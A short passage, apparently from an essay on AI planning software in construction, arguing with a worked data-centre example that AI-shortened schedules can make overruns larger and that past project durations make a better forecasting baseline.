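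AI could even make overruns worse while making construction faster. Suppose a data centre would normally take 100 weeks, and planning software cuts the schedule to 60, the same reduction as in McKinsey's example. If the work then takes 80 weeks, the data centre opens 20 weeks sooner than normal but 33 percent behind schedule. A forecaster who applied an old uplift of 20 percent to the new plan would predict 72 weeks, which is 8 weeks too few. Until enough AI-planned projects have finished, the recorded durations of similar facilities are a safer starting point than the new schedules.
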